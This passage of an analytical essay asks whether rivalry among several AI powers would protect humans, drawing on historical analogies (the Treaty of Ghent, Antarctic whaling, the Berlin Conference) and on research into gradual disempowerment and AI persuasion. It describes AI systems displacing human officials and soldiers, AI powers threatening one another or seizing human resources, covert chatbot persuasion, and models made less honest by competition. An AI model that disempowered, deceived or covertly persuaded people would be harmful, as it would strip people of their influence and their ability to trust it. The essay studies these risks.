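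In a state, taxes on AI profits might replace taxes on wages, so the government would have less to gain from educating its citizens. AI systems would take over policing and defence, and the government would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse an order. It could also predict protests and stop them early. AIs would draft and interpret the laws, which would become too complicated for people to follow. No AI would have to plan a takeover at any stage, and for a long time the results might look good, with less crime and better public services. Citizens might still vote, but their votes would have less and less effect on what the government did.

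Kulveit and colleagues also answer the objection that the state, the economy and culture would keep one another in check. These systems can influence one another in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones. Tobacco companies used their money to sway both lawmakers and public opinion. A remedy in one system can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. And since AI would be cheaper and faster than people in every part of society, each part has the same reason to replace them.

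Competition between countries makes this harder to stop. A country that kept humans in important jobs would give up some wealth and military strength. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. A stable balance of power would not correct this, because each government would consider its rivals' strength, not how they acquired it.

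*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose power. The assumption matters because people who see their influence slipping could try to slow AI down while soldiers and officials are still human. They would have to act fairly early, though, and the first stages are the ones most likely to look like improvements. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest limits on what AIs may own or decide, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth a limit costs, the more reason companies and countries have to evade it. They also suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. These would resemble the personal AIs that Michael Dickens discusses, which belong with the question of clients.

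### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion from the history of oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to build schools or courts for its people, and many such countries are poorer and less free than their resources would suggest, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" when governments live on taxes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, so a rise in the company-tax share towards these levels would be a warning sign. AI could have a stronger effect than oil because it does not run out and could replace the human soldiers and officials that even oil states need.

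One objection is that some oil states treat their people far better than others. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would give rulers less reason to fear a revolt.

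Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse, but point out that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, which few countries can match. That seems less discouraging for AI than for oil, since many of the countries likely to profit most from AI are already democracies. The harder problem is that Norwegians still staff their country's ministries, courts and army. Norway's success is evidence that a democracy can share out wealth that few people worked for, but not that democracy would survive if the state could run without its citizens.

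Researchers also disagree about the resource curse. In a 2011 study that followed countries as far back as 1800 where they could, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Michael Ross has argued that the effect is real but appeared only around 1980, after oil states had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. If Haber and Menaldo are right, the analogy with oil is much weaker, though the argument about soldiers and officials would still stand.

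Pensioners are another possible counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. They vote in large numbers, and working people have parents and expect to grow old. AI powers would have neither parents nor old age as a reason to support people. If people still directed the AIs, the example of pensioners would offer some reassurance to citizens of a country whose leaders had to win elections, but much less to foreigners who depended on that country's AI.

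### When leaving for a rival protects people

In Thompson's model, competition for people who can move restrains each AI. Employers already feel a similar pressure: Drago and Laine note that technology companies have given employees free meals and laundry partly to stop them from leaving for a competitor. A simple calculation shows when this kind of competition protects people. Let *v* be what a ruler gains over a person's lifetime by having that person as a subject, before spending anything on them, and let *k* be what it costs the person to move. A rival would spend up to *v* to attract this person. To keep them, the present ruler therefore has to provide at least

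*v* − *k*.

If *v* is $300,000 and moving costs $50,000, the ruler has to provide benefits worth at least $250,000. If AI reduces *v* to $40,000, the person can no longer gain by moving, and the ruler doesn't have to provide anything. If *v* is negative, because the person takes up land or energy that an AI power could use better, rivals would pay to keep that person out. Adding more rivals doesn't change any of this, because people gain no refuge from extra AI powers that don't want them.

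The French Protestants had skills that Brandenburg wanted. In July 1938, representatives of 32 countries met at Évian to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, whom the Nazi government was driving out after taking most of what they owned. Almost every country declined to admit many more, and only the Dominican Republic offered to take a large number. Germany had many rivals in 1938, several of them hostile to it, but that did not give the refugees somewhere to go.

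Even when rulers want people, they may prefer to keep them by force. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that serfdom tends to arise where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, because free workers could then demand so much that landlords would have little left. Poland's parliament restricted peasants' right to move in 1496. East Germany lost more than 2.5 million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A high *v* makes a rival bid more for people, but it also gives their present ruler more reason to stop them from leaving.

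Landlords in the Commonwealth's Ukrainian lands had trouble stopping serfs from running away, because the frontier was open and the land was nearly empty. They competed for runaways by offering as much as 20 or 30 years without labour dues. These peasants lived under the same king and privileged nobility as the serfs further west, but for a time they had much better terms. As the exemptions ran out, landlords began to demand labour, and many peasants joined the uprising of 1648.

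People might be able to leave an AI power without moving house, by switching their money, data and business to a rival company's systems. Today's customers can do this fairly easily, and AI companies compete hard for them. But a customer who has lost their income is worth little to any company, and AI powers that ran the local police or electricity supply could make switching much harder.

If humans are subjects, a balance among AI powers will have almost no effect on how each power treats its own people, unless those people can move without too much hardship and at least two powers want them enough to compete for them instead of agreeing to send them back.

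## Test four: does a particular AI power have a stake in particular people?

An AI power might care nothing for most humans and still defend some, because it would lose something if a rival took them. Those people would be its clients. Anyone who expects this kind of protection should be able to name the AI power and the people it would defend, and estimate what a rival would have to offer to make that power give them up.

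### What a patron's protection depends on

Suppose a rival attacks a client and also offers the patron something elsewhere if it stays out. The patron will stand by the client if

value of the client + cost of being seen to abandon it ≥ cost of defence + rival's offer.

Suppose a patron values its client at 20 and would lose 15 by defending it. If nobody is watching and the rival offers nothing, defending the client leaves the patron 5 better off, so it does. If the rival offers 25 elsewhere, perhaps by giving up a claim to some power stations, the patron does better to let the client go. An offer of 6 would have been enough, because defending the client gains the patron only 5. The patron would resist an offer of 25 only if it would lose at least 20 from being seen to abandon a client.

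The rival may not need to offer anything, because the patron will give up if the rival can raise the cost of defence from 15 to 21. The calculation also assumes that defence always works. If a weak patron's defence works only half the time, it is worth 10 on average and still costs 15, so the patron may abandon people it values.

Abandoning one client hurts a patron mainly because other clients see it and look for another patron. If they have nowhere else to go, or think their case is different, the patron loses little. Promises made before an attack are also weak evidence, because the patron takes on the burden of defence only if the attack comes.

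### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984) wrote that allies risk both abandonment, in which a partner fails to do what it promised, and entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a conflict over interests they don't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain that firm support may encourage an ally to behave more aggressively, while attempts to restrain it may make it doubt the alliance and leave.

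Human clients would face both dangers, because their AI patron might trade them away or might make them targets by using their power stations and factories in a war with another AI power. The patron would also fear entrapment, since a country that expected an AI to rescue it might pick fights with its neighbours.

Snyder also noticed that a firm, explicit commitment is better at deterring an enemy, but a vague one gives the patron more influence over its ally, because the ally can't take help for granted. Even an AI power that fully intended to defend its clients would therefore have a reason not to say so clearly, and its rivals might misjudge its intentions.

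Snyder argues that choosing between the two dangers is harder when there are several great powers than when there are only two. In the Cold War, the United States had a strategic interest in keeping even weak allies from coming under Soviet control, and those allies had no third superpower to join. With more powers, partners can change sides more easily. Human clients might therefore have less reason to fear abandonment with two AI powers than with six, so more powers may not always be safer. But a patron that only wants to keep its clients' resources from a rival could also destroy those resources.

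### How Britain gave up its native allies at Ghent

Many of the native nations around the Great Lakes were Britain's allies against the United States in the War of 1812. Their land lay between American settlers and Canada. British officials had discussed an Indian barrier state there, on and off, since 1755. It would have kept the Americans away from Canada and protected the fur trade.

The native nations had good reason to be wary. In 1794, after an American army defeated them at Fallen Timbers, they retreated to a nearby British fort and found the gates shut. Britain had armed them, but the fort's commander abandoned them to avoid being drawn into a war with the United States. In *British Honour*, Alan Corbiere (2017) quotes a speech that the Odawa chief Giiminiijaagan made to the British in August 1812. He reminded the British that they had invited his people into an earlier fight with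 the Americans, been beaten, and left their allies to carry on alone.

Britain had too few soldiers to hold Canada without native help, so its officials made promises. In December 1812 Lord Bathurst, the minister responsible for the war and the colonies, agreed that any peace talks must secure native land. A month later the British gave the fur trader Robert Dickson an official speech to deliver to the western nations. In it they told the nations to ignore rumours that the English would make peace whenever it suited them: "My words are pledged to you that this will never happen." The governor, Sir George Prevost, and Lieutenant Colonel McDouall, who commanded at Michilimackinac, an island in Lake Huron, gave similar assurances in 1814.

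When peace talks began at Ghent in August 1814, Britain at first seemed to be keeping its word to its native allies. Its negotiators said they would sign no treaty that left those allies out or failed to give them a permanent boundary, beyond which neither Britain nor the United States could buy land. According to Oxford University Press's *What did the Treaty of Ghent do?*, the plan would have taken 250,000 square miles from the United States, more than 15 percent of its territory. But no native delegates took part in the talks, and the British negotiator Henry Goulburn told John Quincy Adams, an American negotiator, that the boundary was mainly meant to protect Canada.

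The Americans refused, arguing that no foreign power had a right to interfere between the United States and native nations inside its borders. They also cited Britain's peace treaties of 1763 and 1783, which had made no provision for native peoples, as a reason not to protect Britain's native allies now.

The British cabinet feared that if the talks broke down over territory, Americans would unite behind the war. By 19 September it had dropped its insistence on a boundary and asked only that the native nations get back what they had in 1811. It made this demand final on 8 October, and the Americans accepted within a week. Britain went on seeking American territory for itself until November, when the Duke of Wellington advised that the military situation did not justify it. By then ministers expected another year of war to cost £10 million, and Britain was already paying £30 million a year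 in interest on its debts. Peace would save the £10 million and reopen trade with the United States, which was worth more to Britain than a barrier state.

### What Article IX delivered

The National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* gives the full text of the treaty, which deals with native nations in Article IX. The United States promised to end its wars with them and restore "all the possessions, rights, and privileges" they had in 1811, as long as they also stopped fighting. Britain promised the same for any nations it was fighting. Because the American promise went back only to 1811, it left in place an American purchase of 1809 that had taken about three million acres and helped turn the Shawnee leader Tecumseh against the United States.

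Article IX drew no boundary and named nobody to settle disputes. Under the same treaty, rival claims to a few islands off the coast of Maine went to two commissioners and, if they disagreed, to a friendly ruler whose decision would be final. American slaveholders also used the treaty to demand payment for people who had left with British forces. The emperor of Russia arbitrated, and in 1826 Britain agreed to pay $1,204,960. The native nations had no comparable way to enforce Article IX.

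The treaty also gave Michilimackinac back to the United States. Native fighters had helped Britain capture the island in 1812 and hold it in 1814, and the Odawa had suggested giving up more of their own land on the mainland to keep it. McDouall wrote that the British negotiators had been "egregiously duped".

In the south, Andrew Jackson had forced the Creeks to give up more than 20 million acres in the Treaty of Fort Jackson, signed on 9 August 1814, the day after the talks at Ghent opened. Much of that land belonged to Creeks who had fought on Jackson's side, so the United States treated its own clients no better. According to *The Southern Indians In The War of 1812 The Closing Phase*, the Treaty of Ghent cancelled this seizure, but the Americans continued to uphold the Fort Jackson agreement. American officials argued that Article IX did not apply because the Creek war was already over.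 The Creek leader Josiah Francis travelled to London to ask for help and came home with presents but no alliance.

Britain's promises had some substance, since this time it insisted on a treaty article for its allies, but it had little reason to enforce the article once the war was over. The National Park Service's *Re-drawing the Line* notes that British economic interests were shifting from furs, which native hunters supplied, to grain and raw materials. According to Oxford University Press's *The British Alliance of 1812–14*, Indigenous peoples in Canada had kept their position during the colonial wars in return for alliance, and they lost that bargaining tool when peace came. In 1830 responsibility for them passed from the military to civilian officials.

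Corbiere adds that McDouall and Dickson, who made some of the clearest promises, were too junior to influence British diplomacy. Someone's personal AI could be in a similar position. It might sincerely promise to protect its user, but the company that runs it could decide otherwise.

### Could everyone have an AI protector?

Some people hope that humans could avoid relying on a few great patrons if everyone had a powerful AI of their own. Naam expects safety to come partly from the "empowerment of billions". Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, asks how such a world could come about, since whoever builds the strongest AI would have to give it away voluntarily. His plan is gradual:

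1. Give everyone a personal AI that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Improve AI by a small amount, so that the new generation could not defeat all the older AIs combined.
3. Give everyone the new AI, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

Every person has a patron in this balance of power. A developer that kept a new AI for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it would lose.

How small the improvements need to be depends on how many people would join in. Suppose the developer controls a tenth of the world's computing power, and an AI's strength is its computing power multiplied by its quality. If everyone else combines, the developer loses as long as its new AI is less than nine times as good as the old one. If only a third of the remaining computing power is used against the developer, the new AI has to be less than three times as good. If many personal AIs run in the developer's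 data centres, it could switch them off.

Dickens puts the plan's chance of working at "maybe" 1 to 10 percent. One reason for pessimism is that the developer would have to repeat it. If each new generation had a 95 percent chance of being released, the chance of twenty releases in a row would be 36 percent. Dickens also doubts that small steps would help if attack is easier than defence, because one person with a personal AI could then do catastrophic damage.

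He would rather have an international treaty that pauses AI development. He argues that the gradual plan would need many of the same measures, including a binding agreement to advance slowly, monitoring of AI chips and a way to stop any country or company that broke the rules. That weakens the plan as an alternative to a treaty, because governments able to enforce those rules might also be able to enforce a pause.

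Even if the plan worked, it would protect only those who had an AI. Dickens makes this point mainly about animals. People's civil liberties have done very little for farm animals, and nobody is going to give every factory-farmed chicken a superintelligent assistant. He also worries about digital minds and any other beings that can't assert their own rights. People without an AI could have the same problem if everyone else had one to represent their interests.

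### People with weaker AIs, or none

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) compare people's access to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with considerable independence. People can differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. A formally available agent may still be out of reach for someone who can't afford it or doesn't speak a language it handles well.

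Sharp and colleagues argue that these differences matter more than unequal access to earlier technologies, because an agent acts as a delegate. A landlord's agents could negotiate directly with a tenant's agent at a speed neither person could follow. Numbers can partly make up for quality, since several modest agents may do better than one advanced agent, although the benefit shrinks if they are all alike. (Experiments on AI agents that negotiate for people give some idea of what a weaker agent costs its user.)

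People with the fewest alternatives are likely to depend most on their agents, so poor or interrupted service would hurt them most. Users who reach a model through a company's servers may have little control over updates and can lose access. A model that anyone can download avoids these problems, but running it well still takes computers and expertise that rich users are more likely to have.

Whole countries could be in this position. Sharp and colleagues warn that governments might export agents that plan less well or act less independently than the versions they keep at home. A country that relied on such an agent for its defence would be fairly safe from third parties weaker than the exporter, but would have little protection from the exporter.

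One remedy they discuss is "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to an adequate agent, even if others could afford more or better ones. This could work well for tasks such as filling in forms and claiming benefits, where an agent only has to be good enough. When agents compete with each other, the gap in quality between them matters more. If a tenant's agent becomes twice as good while the landlord's becomes ten times as good, the tenant ends up in a weaker position despite having a better agent than before. A fixed minimum would therefore protect people less and less as the best agents improved.

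### A stake that no rival can buy out

Britain valued its native allies as fighters, trading partners and a barrier protecting Canada. All of these had substitutes, so Britain would give up its allies for a good enough offer. An AI might not give up its people this way, because developers can try to shape what it wants. If training gave an AI a lasting concern for certain people, a rival might have nothing to offer that would make up for their loss, just as most parents would not sell a child for any sum. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI patrons would behave like Britain.

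Relying on a patron's concern also makes clients depend more on alignment. Part of the appeal of having many AI powers is that humans might be safe even if most of the AIs did not care about them. These clients need alignment to have worked in at least one AI that is strong enough to defend them.

The AI would have to care about the people themselves. If it valued approval from its users, a rival could offer it a larger number of equally approving users. If it had learned to obey the company that built it, the company could order it to accept a deal. And if it cared equally about all humans, it might give up a million clients to save two million strangers, which could be the right decision but would leave the clients without their protector.

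An AI that would never abandon its user might also help that user in quarrels the user ought to lose, which would harm other people. This is Snyder's entrapment problem again. Developers could make the AI's support conditional, but a rival could then try to persuade it that the conditions for withdrawing had been met.

An AI's concern for its people would also give rivals a reason to threaten them. Dickens warns that AIs with different goals might threaten torture to coerce other AIs, and might carry out the threat. A patron that cannot be bribed might still give in to blackmail, so it would need a way to resist threats without ceasing to care about the people threatened.

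The concern would also have to last. Under Dickens's plan, everyone repeatedly gets a new AI, and each new one would need the same commitment to its user. Looking after people also uses resources that a less caring rival could spend on growth. If a patron grows by 8 percent a year and its rival by 10 percent, a patron that starts out equal will be half the rival's size after 38 years. It might then be unable to defend its people, even if it cared about them as much as ever.

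If humans are clients, their protection will be uneven. Some people could be very safe because a strong AI power cares about them and will not trade them away, while others nearby have a weaker patron or none. Each group will be safe only as long as its patron remains committed to it and strong enough to defend it.

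## Test five: are humans what the AI powers compete for?

People whom no AI power protects may still have something that several AI powers want, which would make these people a contested resource. Their fate would depend on whether an AI power could get what it wants if they were gone.

An AI power could take land, energy and raw materials without needing the people who own them. A power station produces the same electricity whoever lives nearby, so an AI power that wants the station has no reason to keep its present owners alive. But votes, legal authority, attention and regular payments have to come from living people. If AI powers need a minister's signature, the minister is safer, but every rival also has a reason to deceive, bribe or threaten them.

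A resource's value does not always protect it from the powers competing for it. When Iraqi troops retreated from Kuwait in 1991, they set fire to more than 600 oil wells that they could no longer keep.

### Why more rivals use a shared resource more heavily

Suppose AI powers can build power stations along a river, using its water to cool the stations. Each new station warms the water and makes the others less efficient. Suppose also that each station earns 66 minus the number of stations on the river, so with 66 stations nobody earns anything.

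A single owner would build 33 stations, which would earn 33 each, or 1,089 in all. Two owners sharing the river would build 22 each, and their 44 stations would earn 22 each, or 968 in all. Ten owners would build 6 each, and their 60 stations would earn only 360 in all. Rival owners build too much because a new station lowers the earnings of every station on the river, while its owner bears only part of that loss.

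The result holds for any open resource whose returns fall in a straight line as use rises. Let *X* be total use and *X*<sub>0</sub> the level at which all profit is gone, so that each unit of use earns *b*(*X*<sub>0</sub> − *X*). A user who already has *x* units gains that amount by adding one more, but loses *b* on each of the *x*. The user therefore stops when *x* = *X*<sub>0</sub> − *X*. All *N* users stop at the same point, so *X* = *N*(*X*<sub>0</sub> − *X*), which gives

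*X* = *X*<sub>0</sub> × *N* / (*N* + 1).

Total use is half of *X*<sub>0</sub> with one owner, two thirds with two, and ten elevenths with ten.

The people downstream do not appear in this calculation. If the river stays cool enough for them with up to 40 stations, they can live with one owner, who stops at 33, but not with two, who build 44. The second AI power then causes the harm that it was supposed to prevent. (If people can cope with only 30 stations, one owner is already too many.)

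Heavier use of a shared resource does not necessarily destroy it. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) models agents that each decide for a whole population, much as an AI power might decide for everything it controls. In the model, the shared resource gets worse as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never runs out.

Users who meet repeatedly can also agree to use less. If two owners build only 16.5 stations each, on average, each earns about 545 a year instead of 484. An owner who cheats gains about 68 in the first year, then loses about 60 in every later year if the agreement collapses, so two fairly patient owners can keep to it. With ten owners, one who cheats gains about 220 in the first year and loses only about 73 in each later year, so an agreement is harder to keep. Even a perfect agreement reduces use only to the level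 that is best for the owners.

The annual cost of operating on the river limits the number of owners who use it. If it is 400, two owners can make a profit, but a third would reduce each owner's earnings to about 272, which is less than the cost. If it is 35, there is room for ten. AI systems are easy to copy, so many might enter unless something else keeps them out. If the cost is more than 1,089, even a lone owner would lose money, so no one would enter. The figure could include expected losses from a rival's attack.

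### What a shared limit did to Antarctic whales

Nobody owned the Antarctic whales, so the fleets that hunted them were like the owners on the river. Around 1930 nearly all of those fleets were Norwegian or British. Holt describes in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* how overproduction lowered the price of whale oil, and the companies agreed in 1932 to limit the catch and give each expedition a share. Catches fell by about a third from their peak. But Unilever, which produced and traded the oil, soon stopped cooperating, and Japan and Germany sent fleets of their own. In 1937–38 the fleets killed 46,000 whales, more than ever before.

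Towards the end of the Second World War, governments agreed on a limit of 16,000 "blue-whale units" a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six of the smaller sei whales. The scientists who proposed the limit did not know how many whales there were. One of them admitted that if the figure was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing of the past". The whaling convention of 1946 prevented the new International Whaling Commission from dividing the limit among countries or ships, so every fleet could keep catching whales until the combined catch reached the limit and the season closed.

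The figures below, for fleets working at sea, come from the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1965).

| Season | Catcher boats | Days in season | Limit (units) | Catch (units) | Blue whales caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | 162 | 115 | 16,000 | 16,364 | 6,862 |
| 1951–52 | 263 | 64 | 16,000 | 16,008 | 5,124 |
| 1955–56 | 257 | 58 | 15,000 | 14,874 | 1,611 |
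| 1959–60 | 220 | 102 | 15,000 | 15,512 | 1,230 |
| 1962–63 | 201 | 117 | 15,000 | 11,306 | 947 |
| 1963–64 | 190 | 118 | 10,000 | 8,429 | 112 |

At first the rivals mainly wasted money rather than whales. Between 1946–47 and 1955–56 the number of boats rose from 129 to 257, but the season became so short that their total days of work barely changed. The companies had more reason to resist a lower limit because they had paid for the extra boats. Countries that joined late, such as the Soviet Union, had especially large investments to recover.

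The total also hid the decline of the blue whale. As blue whales became rare, crews filled the limit with fin whales and later with sei whales. They still killed any blue whales they met, because the other species paid for the voyage. (The very low figure for 1963–64 is partly due to a new ban on killing blue whales in most of the Antarctic.) A joint limit on how much AI powers take from humans could fail in a similar way, because the powers could respect it and still take everything from the people who live in the most valuable places.

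Five countries began negotiating national shares of the catch in 1958 and agreed on them in 1962, when there were already too few whales to fill the limit. Holt quotes two whaling historians who observed that the limit was lowered each time only after the fleets had failed to catch what it allowed. By 1968–69 the limit was down to 3,200 units, under a policy of catching fewer fin and sei whales than the populations could replace (Committee for Whaling Statistics, *International Whaling Statistics LXIV*, 1969). Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that Antarctic blue whales had fallen from about 239,000 before whaling to about 360 in the early 1970s. The commission voted for a general ban on commercial whaling in 1982. By then many of its members had given up whaling or had never whaled, so they lost little from the ban.

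### Where rivals stayed out

Rivalry can also keep everyone away from a resource. Lewis and Clark recorded the animals they killed as they crossed North America between 1804 and 1806. In August 1806 Clark wrote that he had seen the most wild animals in the country between nations at war. In 1999 the palaeoecologists Paul Martin and Christine Szuter argued from these records that large game was plentiful across much of present-day Montana because the area was a war zone, where hunters risked meeting their enemies. Further west, where people could hunt more safely, game was scarce.

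Lyman and Wolverton (2002) criticise this argument in *The Late Prehistoric–Early Historic Game Sink in the Northwestern United States*. Climate, habitat and the earlier spread of each species also influenced where bison and elk lived, so war cannot explain the whole pattern. Still, the mechanism is plausible. Oregon State University points to a modern parallel in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, which is richer in wildlife than the land around it.

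Martin and Szuter took the idea of a buffer zone from the ethnohistorian Harold Hickerson, who in 1965 described the land between the Ojibwe and the Dakota in the upper Mississippi valley. Hickerson argued that deer survived there while hunters on both sides feared attack, and became scarce when a truce let both sides hunt. Humans living in a buffer zone between AI powers could likewise be in the most danger when those powers were at peace.

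A war zone is also a worse refuge for people than for animals. A crane can live in a minefield more easily than a farmer can, and when the Korean zone was created in 1953, almost everyone who lived there had to leave. Humans would be safe between two AI powers only if whatever kept the powers out did not harm humans or cut them off from food and electricity.

The Antarctic Treaty kept rivals out by agreement. Twelve countries signed it in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new one. The treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests, and it lets the main parties inspect one another's stations at any time. In 1991 the parties also agreed to ban mining.

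Leaving the land unused cost little, however, because nobody was making money from it in 1959. The money was in the surrounding sea, where four of the countries that signed the treaty (Britain, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union) were hunting whales. The freeze on claims did not help the whales because, as Holt notes, it left those waters as high seas, which no country controlled. The whaling agreements also had nothing like the treaty's inspections until the industry was almost over. The same governments nearly exhausted the whales while protecting the land, which they were not yet using.

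The mining ban is more encouraging, because some of the countries that accepted it had expected Antarctic minerals to be worth something one day. It suggests that AI powers, or the people who direct them, would most easily agree to leave something alone before any of them began to profit from it.

### How the Berlin Conference rewarded moving in

The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 shows what rivals may agree to when they expect to profit soon. Fourteen states took part, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. The delegates agreed on rules for new claims along the African coast but did not draw most of the continent's borders, despite a common belief that they did. A power that took possession of coastal land had to notify the others and establish enough authority to protect existing rights. The American delegate, John Kasson, suggested also requiring the inhabitants' consent, but the conference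 did not adopt this. The powers promised to look after the inhabitants' welfare but provided no means of enforcing the promise.

Like the discovery rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, these rules settled claims between the powers. They also encouraged the powers to hurry, because a power that left a coast alone could lose it to a rival that sent officials and soldiers. By 1914 Europeans ruled nearly all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia.

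Under the Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, a country that builds a station gains no title to the land beneath it. The cases also differed in profit and danger. By the 1880s quinine, steamboats and better rifles had made the African interior much easier and safer to enter, and Europeans expected to find rubber, palm oil and minerals there. Antarctica was very expensive to enter and had little on land to sell. The country between warring Native nations had plenty of game, but hunters risked being killed there. Rivals therefore leave a resource alone when the expense and danger of entering outweigh what each of them could gain, or when they agree that nobody may use it and can check that nobody does.

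The territory humans occupy looks more like Africa in 1884 than Antarctica in 1959, because its power stations, factories and data centres are profitable immediately. AI powers may have no empty frontier to fear crossing, since their computers are already among human towns and use the same electricity grids.

A joint ban on taking human property would be easier to monitor than whaling was, since a new power station is hard to hide. The difficulty is getting AI powers to want one. In the model of two powers dividing a prize of 100, each gets about 50 from an equal partition, so a ban would have to be worth at least that much to each. It might be, if they expected any division to lead to a ruinous war later. Overlapping claims and fear of a military contest helped produce the Antarctic Treaty. But rivals with the same fears can also agree on a border, as the European powers often did in Africa.

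### Competing for votes, money and attention

AI powers might compete for people's consent instead of their land. If the law requires a human vote or signature for an important decision, an AI power that obtains it gains an advantage over its rivals. AI powers could still need human consent after they stop needing human labour, because a vote counts the same however slowly the voter thinks. But they will need it only as long as they treat votes and signatures as binding on one another.

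It also protects some people much more than others. If a decision needs only the approval of nine judges, rivals will concentrate on those nine. And a power that persuades someone to hand over authority permanently no longer needs that person.

Poland's nobles were in a similar position because they elected their king, and foreign governments paid large bribes for their votes. In 1733 most of them chose Stanisław Leszczyński, whom France supported. Russia sent an army, and a smaller group of nobles elected Augustus of Saxony under its protection. France went to war over the election but abandoned Leszczyński's claim in a settlement that gave him the duchy of Lorraine, which would pass to France when he died. The nobles had profited from the competition for their votes, but they lost the choice once Russia used force and France accepted compensation.

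Even when force is ruled out, rivals who need people's approval can win it either by giving people what they want, as businesses and politicians sometimes do, or by changing what people want or believe. Suppose an AI power can win someone's vote by spending $50 on public services or $5 on a conversation. It will choose the conversation, and competition from other AI powers will not improve the services. Whether people gain from this competition therefore depends partly on how well AI persuasion works.

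AI persuasion works very well in short conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a non-political chat. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

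In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate ones did, and people were poor at noticing false claims. Rival AI powers would therefore have little reason to be truthful unless someone else checked their claims.

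But most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no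 question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is good evidence against the fear that anyone who runs a popular chatbot can already steer a country. If 30 percent of voters used a chatbot that moved each of them by 1 point on average, the result would move by 0.3 points, enough to decide only a very close vote. The evidence is less reassuring about officials or company directors, because an AI adviser might openly try to persuade them every day as part of its job.

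In both experiments, people heard from one persuader at a time, so the results do not show what happens when rival AIs argue for different sides. Their effects might cancel out, or the more persuasive AI might win. Current models differ in persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people, and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all sides could use equally good models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for.

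In *Moloch's Bargain*, the nearest thing to a test of competition, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained each model on the versions a simulated audience preferred. Training made the messages more successful in most cases, but it also increased misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In one model's social media posts, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. These rates are low and the audience was artificial, though in a follow-up with real people, one trained model's sales pitches won 56 percent of comparisons. The study suggests that competition for approval can make AI systems less honest even when nobody asks them to lie.

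Attention is an open resource too. Each message that competes for a person's attention makes the others less effective, but its sender bears only part of that loss. As with the river, ten AI powers would therefore use up more of people's attention than two. Unlike a river, people can protect themselves a little by refusing to listen.

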